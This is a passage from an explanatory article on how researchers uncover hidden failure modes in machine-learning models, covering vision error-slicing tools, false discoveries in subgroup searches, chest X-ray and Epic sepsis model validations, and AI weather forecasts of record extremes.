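| Groups from Domino | 73% |
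| Groups from PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random mistakes | 35% |
| All | 51% |

Only Domino's lead over random mistakes was statistically significant. By the paper's definition, the samples came from the same test images that the tools had searched, so images from a new source would have been a stricter check.

Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images on display were no more likely to be correct (60%) than descriptions of all groups from the two tools (61%). Johnson and colleagues suggest this happens because the tools look for errors. A tool might show ten snowy stop signs that the model missed and leave out ninety that it recognised. The three students who saw each group all agreed on what it showed in only a quarter of cases.

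### Letting language models name the groups

More recent tools leave much of the describing to language models. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses a GPT model to list attributes that might cause errors, such as pose, lighting and background clutter, and to tag every image with them. A program then checks combinations of tags, skipping any with fewer than ten images and flagging those on which the model being tested scores more than 20 points below its average. For a ResNet-18 that classified five kinds of bear, it flagged 1,086 combinations of three tags. One was white teddy bears not holding anything, which the ResNet-18 tended to confuse with polar bears.

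Tags can't easily express a relation such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", so *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a tool from Apple, uses whole phrases. A language model proposes phrases for likely failures, some from general knowledge and others from descriptions of the images. A vision-language model scores how well each object fits each phrase, and the tool keeps a phrase only if errors become more common as the fit improves. It dropped "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend.

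To compare the tools, three experts studied the errors of several object detectors and defined 21 failing groups. A language model then judged whether each group proposed by a tool matched one of the experts' groups. GH-ESD proposed 102 groups, of which 74% matched, while HiBug2 proposed 3,666, of which 36% matched. The test was easier than real use because the researchers had replaced every error outside the experts' groups with the correct answer, which removed most of the random errors that could mislead a search.

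The 74% therefore measures agreement with experts who had studied the same images, not the share of groups on which the model would still fail in new images. Chen and colleagues come closer to testing that. They asked GPT to predict failing groups that the validation images had not revealed, and the bear classifier's accuracy on these was 18.4% lower than its overall accuracy. That figure is an average, so some of the predicted groups may have been no harder than usual. Johnson and colleagues provide the most direct measurement among these studies, 61% for groups from Domino and PlaneSpot together, but it concerns older tools and human descriptions.

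A fluent description can also give the wrong cause. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, warn that a separate language model has no access to how the tested model reached its answer. Their method works on models that first predict concepts a person would recognise, such as "dark skin", and base their answer only on those concepts. It can then change one concept at a time to find which ones affect the answer. However, a team has to choose this kind of model before training. *VISLIX* (2025) uses language models to describe the groups, but developers can also test their own ideas by typing a description to retrieve matching images.

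Other tools actively look for new failures. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to generate increasingly complex questions about images and expose a model's blind spots. The search described in *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) decides where to look by how often the model has failed so far. It draws images from source s with a probability proportional to

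0.35/(number of sources) + 0.65 × (failure rate on s so far)

If one of four sources had a 40% failure rate and the other three had 10%, about 43% of the images would come from the first source and 19% from each of the others. The constant term keeps the search from abandoning sources that look safe. The search began with weaknesses suggested by people, but it also found kinds of failure they had not suggested, including refusals to answer and gibberish arithmetic. Because the search favours difficult sources, the failure rate in its sample will be higher than in ordinary use.

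### Why long searches produce false findings

A program that checks thousands of groups will find some with very low scores even if the model has no weakness there. Suppose a model is right on 78% of images, and a program searches 10,000 groups of ten images each. In 20 of the groups, the model has a real weakness, with a true accuracy of 40%. The other 9,980 are no harder than average. Like HiBug2, the program flags any group that scores more than 20 percentage points below the average, which here means five or fewer right out of ten.

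An ordinary group scores badly enough to be flagged 4.8% of the time by chance, while a group with a real weakness is flagged 83% of the time. The team then collects 50 new images for each flagged group and applies the same cut-off.

| | Ordinary groups | Real weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Searched | 9,980 | 20 |
| Flagged in the search | about 478 | about 17 |
| Still below the cut-off on 50 new images | probably none | about 17 |

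About 97% of the flagged groups are false findings, and each looks like a serious problem because the model got at least half of the group's images wrong. On new images from these groups, the model's accuracy returns to around 78%. Real searches check overlapping groups, such as "white bears" and "white bears indoors". The overlap makes false findings appear in clusters, where they can look like independent evidence for each other, but it doesn't change their expected number.

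The example doesn't show how many of HiBug2's 1,086 groups were false, since many may have had far more than ten images. With 50 images per group, the search would have flagged only about one in 2,300 ordinary groups. Raising the minimum group size therefore removes most false findings but also hides failures on rare inputs.

Statisticians can also correct for the number of groups without new data. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the groups by p-value, the probability that an ordinary group would do at least as badly by chance. If there are m groups and the team will accept a share q of false findings, it finds the largest k for which

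k-th smallest p-value ≤ (k/m) × q

and keeps the first k groups. Zhang and colleagues report that one version of their check gave stable results under this correction.

With small groups, though, the correction also discards most real failures. In the example, with q set at 5%, a group would need at least nine mistakes out of ten to pass, and a group with a true accuracy of 40% makes that many less than 5% of the time. Testing on new images is a much better way to separate real failures from false ones. It also tests the wording of the description, because somebody has to collect the images from the description alone.

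Checking 50 images for each of 495 groups would take almost 25,000 images. To reduce the work, a team could confirm only the failures that would do serious harm, or set aside half of its labelled images before the search and use them for confirmation. The second option takes less work, but those images come from the same source as the rest, so the team won't learn whether the failure also occurs in use. A team that rewords a description after it fails the check needs another new sample.

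### Acting on a confirmed failure

Once teams confirm a failure, they usually start by collecting more data of that kind. Chen and colleagues added 500 images from the bear classifier's worst groups to its training data, and accuracy on a separate test set rose from 78.0% to 83.9%. Adding 500 random images instead raised it to 81.7%.

Improving a classifier on one group of images can make it worse on others. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues retrained the classifier on 20 images of white, sitting teddy bears. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 87.5% on that group and from 84.0% to 86.2% on groups that shared one of its tags, but fell from 82.9% to 79.1% on the remaining groups. They measured these changes on the same validation images they had used to flag the group, so part of the large gain may be luck.

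A team can also change the model or how it trains. Zhang and colleagues gave extra weight during training to images of bicycles partly hidden by a person. This raised the model's average precision on bicycles, a detection score out of 100, from 27.2 to 33.6. Ordinary further training on bicycle images raised it only to 28.6. Some practitioners in the Microsoft study suggested using a larger model when the model seemed to use one feature for two unrelated classes.

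Confirmed failures are also useful for testing later versions of a model. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) describes a search for image changes that make a robot's vision fail on used laptops, which vary in wear, screws and stickers. Developers can reuse those changes to test a newer model or add them to its training data, but according to the paper, passing the old cases doesn't guarantee that the new model is robust.

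If a repair is too slow or too expensive, the team can narrow the operating domain. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a carmaker that delays releasing its new model in snowy regions because the model misses stop signs in snow. If the description of the failure is wrong, the company loses customers in those regions needlessly, and the model keeps failing elsewhere. Narrowing the domain also requires someone to recognise the condition in time. Snow can be forecast, but the team can't predict when the next person on camera will be wearing a dark trench coat, so that kind of failure needs a repair or a fallback.

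## Hospital models: high averages that hide failing patients

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model usually sees an average score, often from patients at other hospitals. The patients on whom the model does badly may have no obvious trait in common. Medical researchers look for such failures mainly through *external validation*, which means testing a model on patients from a hospital that supplied none of its training data.

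### A pneumonia model that recognised hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They measured performance by AUC, the share of pairs of one sick and one healthy patient in which the network gives the sick patient the higher score.

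A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two sources combined, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai and 0.733 on those from NIH. The combined score can be higher than both because it also includes comparisons between patients from different hospitals, and those comparisons were easy. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of NIH X-rays, so a network could score well just by identifying where an image came from.

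About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. AUC is the share of pairs, one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, that are ranked correctly. Ranking Mount Sinai X-rays above NIH ones gets 0.91 × 0.80, or 73%, of pairs right. In another 25%, both images come from the same hospital, and guessing gets half of those right. That adds up to an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a rule that ranked patients by hospital and ignored the images.

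A network trained to recognise the hospital did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency ones without error in 6,254 images. The researchers later found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency images with inverted colours. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients, so even a model built for one hospital could have learned to predict it from the department that took the X-ray.

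To test whether unequal disease rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients. Each set drew half its patients from each hospital, and 5% of each set had pneumonia, but the share of pneumonia cases from each hospital varied. They tested models trained on these sets on X-rays from the same two hospitals and from a third source, Indiana University's patient network.

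| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as at those hospitals. Unequal rates raised its score at the training hospitals by up to 0.16 and opened a large gap between that score and the Indiana score. The Indiana data included only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so each Indiana score is uncertain by roughly 0.09 either way, and the differences among them could be due to chance.

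Combining the hospitals' data may well have produced a better network for Indiana's patients than using either source alone. The network trained on all the original data from both scored 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for the networks trained on one source. But anyone who expected it to score 0.931 there would have been badly misled.

External validation also can't reveal a shortcut that works at every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A model that detects the tube could score well everywhere and still miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

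### How OODSelect searches for a reversal

Zech and colleagues compared whole hospitals, while Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues looked for failures hidden within the data from a single new hospital (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, 2025). Their method, OODSelect, searches the new data for a subset on which models with better scores on familiar data do worse. On such a subset, picking the model with the best familiar score, as accuracy on the line seems to justify, would tend to give worse results.

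The method has four steps:

1. Train many models on the same data, varying their design, pre-training and settings, and measure each one's accuracy on held-out familiar data.
2. Run every model on every new image. Write Zᵢⱼ = 1 if model i gets image j right and 0 if it gets it wrong.
3. Decide how many images to select, S.
4. Find the S images on which higher familiar accuracy goes most consistently with lower accuracy.

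Let sⱼ be 1 if the search selects image j and 0 if it leaves it out. Model i's accuracy on the selected images is then

aᵢ = (Zᵢ₁s₁ + Zᵢ₂s₂ + …) / S

and the search tries to

minimise corr(Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy), Φ⁻¹(a)), with s₁ + s₂ + … = S

Here "corr" is the correlation across all the models, from 1 (a perfect upward line) to −1 (a perfect downward line). Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform, which Miller and colleagues used to straighten the lines.

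A computer can't try every possible subset of tens of thousands of images. OODSelect therefore lets each sⱼ take any value between 0 and 1, and adjusts all of them a little at a time to reduce

corr(Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy), Φ⁻¹(a)) + λ × (S − (s₁ + s₂ + …))²

The second term penalises selecting too many or too few images, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The values end up close to 0 or 1. The search usually finds a good subset, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

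### The chest X-ray result

Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models to decide whether a chest X-ray shows anything abnormal, using four public collections from different hospital systems. They then tested the models on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth system. The correlation between the models' accuracy on the familiar systems and their accuracy on the new one was 0.86, so the overall results showed no sign of a problem. Yet OODSelect found 55,000 of the new X-rays, 77% of the total, on which the correlation was negative. It is −0.60 in the paper's main text and −0.46 in the detailed results. Both are stronger than −0.3, the researchers' cut-off for a weak negative correlation.

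The detailed results also compare OODSelect with two simpler ways of choosing images, picking them at random and taking those that the most models got wrong:

| X-rays selected | OODSelect | Random | Most misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.93 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | −0.99 | 0.84 | −0.37 |
| 30,000 | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 50,000 | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
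| 60,000 | −0.02 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| All 71,433 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Salaudeen and colleagues report that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions (which affect the lining around the lungs) and patients with an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest, which contains the heart). Their evidence is that some kinds of patient were more common in the selected group than in the full set. For example, one category of pleural condition appeared in 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of all X-rays. The mix of sexes and races and the share of patients with support devices, such as tubes, also differed by more than chance would explain.

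These differences are too small for a doctor to use to identify which patients are at risk. Most patients would be in the selected group whether or not they had the pleural condition. OODSelect has therefore found only part of a describable failure mode.

### What a subset of 55,000 means

It would be easy to conclude that better models fail 77% of the new hospital's patients, but a negative correlation shows much less than that. Here is an invented example with three models and 1,000 new images:

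| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar data | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 200 images where better models do worse | 70% | 65% | 60% |
| 600 images where all models do equally well | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 200 images where better models do better | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| The first 800 images together | 73.75% | 72.5% | 71.25% |
| All 1,000 images | 67% | 70% | 73% |

OODSelect could select the first 800 images, giving a correlation of almost exactly −1 on 80% of the data. But better models do worse on only 200 of those images, and across all 800 the best model is 2.5 points behind the worst. Correlation measures how closely the models' results follow a line, regardless of how much they differ. A subset can also grow by including images that don't affect the correlation, or even some on which better models do better, as long as the images on which they do worse outweigh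 these.

The X-ray results are consistent with this. The correlation is close to −1 for 30,000 images and weakens as the subset grows, as it would if the search had run out of images on which better models do worse. The number of patients whom a better model actually fails is probably well below 55,000.

In a widely quoted summary, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data" (Jarvis, 2026, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*). Those percentages are the sizes of the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. A correlation of −0.3 is a loose tendency among hundreds of models, so the model with the best average need not be the worst on the subset.

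If a hospital chooses one model for all its patients, the model with the highest average accuracy is still likely to get the most X-rays right. Accuracy on the hidden subset of patients matters if mistakes on them do more harm, or if the hospital could use a different model for them.

### Six other tests

Salaudeen and colleagues repeated the search on six more test sets. The table gives the largest subset in each that passed their cut-off. Its last column uses *rank correlation*, which depends only on the order of the models, so a few unusually bad ones cannot dominate the result.

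| New data | Models | Correlation on all data | Largest subset | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 0.85 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 710 | 0.98 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 944 | 0.80 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 4,200 | 0.95 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 944 | 0.99 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
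| Wildlife cameras | 2,980 | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 2,804 | 0.81 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues write that using rank correlations does not change their conclusions. That holds for the X-rays and the online comments, but the correlation changes sign on the subsets from tissue hospital 5 and PACS. A smaller subset of 15,000 slides from hospital 5 does have a clearly negative rank correlation (−0.71), so there may be a real but smaller reversal there. The evidence for PACS is very weak, because the subset has only 250 of the 3,929 sketches, and the researchers warn that such a small selection may not be informative.

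### Did the search create the effect?

OODSelect picks images because they show a reversal, so one could object that finding a reversal proves nothing. The random subsets don't resolve this objection, because they show only that the correlation stays positive when images are chosen arbitrarily.

Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of their models to choose the images and 20% to tune the search, then calculated the reported correlations on the remaining 20%, about 360 models in the X-ray experiment. The reversal still appeared in these models, which the search had never used. It should have disappeared there if the search had only exploited coincidences in which models got which images right. The reversal also persisted, though more weakly, when the models used to choose the images differed in design from those used to check the result.

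PACS helps here too. If the search could produce a large reversal from any data, it should have produced one from the sketches.

However, the checks only tested new models on the same images. The vision teams address false findings by collecting new images that fit a description, but OODSelect usually doesn't provide one. Salaudeen and colleagues tried having language and vision models write descriptions, which included "extreme weather conditions" for the PACS sketches, but they report that the results were inconsistent. So nobody has shown that the next 71,433 patients at the same hospital would include a similar group.

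All the models also learned from the same four X-ray collections, so the held-out models may have learned the same quirk of that data as the models that chose the images. The researchers were looking for such quirks if they are spurious correlations, but a developer with different training data might not have the same problem.

Wrong labels could produce a similar pattern. A model that reads a mislabelled image correctly is marked wrong, so better models score worse on such images. The comparison with the most misclassified images was partly meant to rule this out, since mislabelled images should be common among them. The correlation was zero on the 1,000 most misclassified X-rays, perhaps because nearly every model failed on all of them. It was −0.44 on the 7,500 most misclassified, so label errors or the difficulty of the images may explain some of the effect.

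Some evidence suggests that wrong labels are not the main cause. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested general vision-language models that they had not trained on the task. Among these, models with higher accuracy on familiar data also tended to be more accurate on the selected X-rays (a correlation of 0.94). Wrong labels should have hurt the better models here too. The researchers are cautious about this result because the models may have seen the public datasets during training.

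### Labels from the new hospital

OODSelect compares each model's answer for each new image with the correct one, so every image must be labelled. A hospital would have to label a large number of its own X-rays before it could use OODSelect to screen a model. The method also needs hundreds of models, while a hospital buying software may have two or three to compare.

Salaudeen and colleagues also tried selecting the new images that looked least like the training images, which needs no labels. The correlations often stayed positive, and the method missed the reversals that OODSelect found. A hospital therefore can't assume that the patients a model fails are the ones whose X-rays look unusual.

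The researchers have released their subsets, so developers of new X-ray models can report accuracy on the 55,000 images as well as overall accuracy. A hospital that has already labelled a few thousand X-rays would probably do better to compare candidate models directly on the groups of patients for whom a missed diagnosis is most dangerous.

### Outside tests of the Epic sepsis alarm

Hospitals sometimes adopt a model long before anyone outside the company that made it has tested it. More than half of US hospitals use medical-records software from Epic Systems, which released a sepsis alarm called the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model scores each patient's risk of developing sepsis every 15 minutes. Its AUC was 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents and earlier studies with health systems, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan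 Medicine patients*.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, in what they described as its first independent validation. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an AUC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%. Only 843 of those patients, about one in eight, had sepsis. The model missed another 1,709 patients with sepsis, two-thirds of all those who had it.

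The two sets of AUCs differ largely because Epic and the Michigan team counted different predictions as correct. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Singh considers Epic's definition less useful to hospitals and patients, though he doesn't call its analysis wrong.

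Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would use a higher one. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed".

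A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would also have missed more than two-thirds of the sepsis patients. AUC covers every possible threshold, so the choice of threshold can't explain a score of 0.63. The model flagged 183 patients who had sepsis but had not received timely antibiotics, which is a real benefit. To find them, staff would have had to respond to 6,971 flagged stays, about 38 for each such patient.

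Later work supported the concern about timing. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients received treatment or tests. Like a model that recognises a chest tube, the alarm seems to have relied on signs that doctors had already noticed the problem.

The Epic sepsis model's performance also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*), so it was likely to be least useful to the hospitals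 that most needed an alarm.

### Version 2, tested in four health systems

In June 2022, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that an updated version of its sepsis model was giving more timely alerts and fewer false positives (*Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*). Version 2 followed that November, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. It replaced a fixed-weight formula with a set of decision trees that each hospital trains on its own patients' data, using a clinical definition of sepsis.

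Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. For a fair comparison, they set the threshold in each system so that the alarm caught 60% of the sepsis cases they scored.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
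| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold (score out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis patients left out | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Version 2 beat the original on every measure in all four systems. The original's AUCs on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's own tests of version 2 had given AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the outside results roughly matched or exceeded the company's.

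Each hospital still needs its own test because a threshold that works at one may miss too many cases at another. Michigan had to lower its threshold to 14 to catch 60% of cases, so it would catch fewer with MetroHealth's threshold of 35.

The last row of the table lists patients excluded from the AUC. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded people who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. They made up 30.1% of sepsis patients at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the share of sepsis cases the alarm caught from 60% to about 42%. An early warning might have added little for people already so ill on arrival, but hospitals should know that the headline figure excludes them.

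Staff who answer individual alerts will also see more false alarms than the table suggests, because it counts each hospital visit once. If an alert counts as correct only when sepsis follows within 12 hours, hospitals would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the total considerably, but most remaining alerts were still false.

Wong and colleagues checked whether the alarm's performance differed by age, sex, race or ethnicity, and found that the groups' different sepsis rates largely accounted for any differences. They suspect that the alarm does worse for patients who develop sepsis after admission. It did better in the two hospital systems where more cases began in the emergency department. But the researchers didn't measure its performance separately for the two groups of patients, and the systems differed in other ways, so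 this explanation is likely but still needs to be tested.

Doctors in the study could see the alerts, which may have prompted them to order the cultures and antibiotics that the definition of sepsis depends on. That would make the alarm look more accurate, but sepsis rates did not change after the switch to version 2, so the effect was probably small. The study also didn't measure whether the alarm saved lives. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

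## Weather forecasts: testing models on storms and heat beyond the record

Most AI weather models learn from the same public archive, so researchers can control how a test differs from the training data. They can delete every storm above a certain strength, train a model on the rest and test it on the stronger storms. Hospitals have less control when they test a model on new patients, because they rarely know how closely those patients resemble the ones in its training data.

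Conventional forecasting programs solve the equations of atmospheric physics. An AI weather model learns from past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, and repeats that step to forecast days ahead. These models are usually trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They are very accurate on average. One such model, GraphCast, beat the leading physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures, as Messori, Lau and colleagues note in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026). Those measures cover the whole globe and every test day, so rare extremes barely affect them.

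### Removing strong storms from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether a model can learn about the strongest tropical cyclones from weaker ones. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but missing from the historical record. They used FourCastNet, an AI weather model that is relatively cheap to train, and prepared five training sets:

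- all the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015
- the same data without strong tropical cyclones anywhere, which removed a quarter of it
- the same data without a random quarter, keeping all the strong cyclones
- the same data without strong cyclones in the western Pacific
- the same data without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic

A cyclone counted as strong if its central pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which is roughly Category 3 or above on the five-step hurricane scale. The researchers trained five models on each set, with different random starting values. They tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, and ran each model from 51 slightly different starting conditions per storm.

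The models trained without strong cyclones were as accurate as those trained on all the data for global weather and for Category 1 and 2 storms. They also predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well, but failed to predict their strength. When Hurricane Lee formed in 2023, its winds rose by 140 km/h in a day. Nearly all the forecasts from models trained on strong cyclones showed Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast from the models trained without them showed Lee weakening at first and then staying above 980 hPa for five days, so people relying on those forecasts would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 storm.

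The same thing happened across all 20 storms. When a forecast began after a storm was already stronger than anything in the training data, the model predicted that the storm would weaken. A few runs reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable. Models trained without a random quarter of the data did about as well as those trained on all of it, so the smaller training set did not cause the failure.

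Models that lacked strong cyclones from only one ocean did much better there. They predicted that every test storm in that ocean would intensify, and many of their forecasts went well below 970 hPa. In the western Pacific, they matched the models trained on all the data for 3 of the 13 storms and did worse on the other 10, possibly because that ocean supplies about half of all strong cyclones and removing those left far fewer to learn from.

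All the models were trained on data that included low pressures. Even the training set without strong tropical cyclones had many pressures below 988 hPa, from storms outside the tropics. But wind speed is linked much more loosely to pressure in those storms than in tropical cyclones, where winds rise sharply as pressure falls. A value can therefore be common in the training data even when the type of event it belongs to is missing. A type of event can also be missing from the training data for one ocean but present in the data for another.

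Sun and colleagues checked whether the failure could be explained by models not reproducing the known balance between wind and pressure in real cyclones. The models trained on all the data reproduced that balance no better than the ones trained without strong cyclones, so enforcing it might not help with unseen storms.

The experiment tested one model on one kind of weather. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to behave similarly because they learn in much the same way, but they did not test any. Each of the 25 versions of the model took about a week to train on four processors, and most newer models need more computing to train.

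### Heat, cold and wind records in 2020

It takes fewer resources to test finished models on weather that breaks records. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) did this for 2018 and 2020 in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They divided the world's land into small grid cells and found each cell's highest and lowest temperatures and highest wind speed for each calendar month from 1979 to 2017. Anything beyond those values in the test years counted as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heatwave can produce thousands of heat records in neighbouring cells.

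One study compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, a physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Over all of 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES did better at almost every lead time (how far ahead a forecast looks). The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated the ones that occurred. The further the weather went past the old record, the more they underestimated it, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near the most extreme value in the training data.

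Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models had a structural problem with extrapolation. Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, said in a press release from the German university KIT (2026) that "physics-based models remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

### Why a perfect average forecast looks too low

Two papers from October 2026 disputed this conclusion: *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, by Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, and *Beyond the record*, by Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues. Both argue that the AI models and HRES produced different kinds of forecast. The atmosphere is chaotic, so the same starting information is compatible with many outcomes. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to forecast the average of those outcomes, while HRES simulates one of them.

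They also object to scoring only the cases in which a record fell. Suppose a town's record is 40°C, and on each of 100 summer days the best available information leaves five equally likely temperatures: 35, 37, 39, 41 and 43°C. The perfect forecast of the average is 39°C every day. If each temperature then occurs on 20 days, the results are:

| Days scored | Number of days | Average temperature | Forecast | Average error |
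|---|---|---|---|---|
| All days | 100 | 39°C | 39°C | 0 |
| Days above the record | 40 | 42°C | 39°C | 3°C too low |
| Days more than 2°C above the record | 20 | 43°C | 39°C | 4°C too low |

The forecast is as good as it can be and has no ceiling. It looks too low on record days because the selection keeps the hot outcomes and throws away the cool ones that were just as likely. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove this in general. If μ is the ideal average forecast, Y the outcome and t the threshold, then on the selected cases

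average error = μ − (average of Y when Y is above t)

This is negative whenever outcomes on both sides of t are possible, and it stays the same or falls as t rises. So an underestimate that grows with the size of the record isn't evidence of a ceiling. The average forecast in the example also never predicts a record, although 40 occur, so a shortage of forecast records isn't evidence of a ceiling either.

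The example does not explain why HRES did better, though. A perfect single simulation with the same information would produce one of the five temperatures at random. On the 40 record days its forecasts would also average 39°C, because that information does not show which days will turn out hot. Its typical error (the root mean square) on those days would be 4.2°C, compared with 3.2°C for the average forecast. It would predict 40 records, the correct number, but only about 16 would be on the right days.

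So the smaller errors of HRES need another explanation. HRES may have had better information, or the AI models may really be worse on record days. A forecast that is consistently too warm would also do better on those days. In the example, adding 3°C to every forecast removes the average error on record days but makes the forecasts 3°C too high overall.

Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem, which statisticians call the *forecaster's dilemma*. As a check, they also scored only the cases in which GraphCast and HRES had both forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES still did better.

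### The choice of reference data

Another possible explanation is the data that the researchers treated as the truth. There isn't a thermometer in every grid cell, so they compare forecasts with a reconstruction of the weather. This can be ERA5 or ECMWF's own analysis, its best estimate of the weather at the moment HRES starts. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed common practice and judged the AI models by ERA5 and HRES by the analysis. HRES also did best when they judged every model by the analysis.

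Van Velthoven and colleagues took forecasts for 2020, on a coarser grid, and scored them all against each dataset in turn. The table gives typical errors for forecasts made two days ahead, on the same set of records, which they had selected using ERA5.

| | Heat, judged by ERA5 | Heat, judged by the analysis | Wind, judged by ERA5 | Wind, judged by the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27°C | 0.87°C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
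| GraphCast | 1.42°C | 1.40°C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48°C | 1.42°C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42°C | 1.49°C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

For heat, the model whose training or starting data is closest to the reference data does best. The reversal also appears when the selection depends only on the forecasts, which may be why the check by Zhang and colleagues did not change their result. These figures make the heat comparison weak evidence for either side, but they don't show which dataset is closer to the truth.

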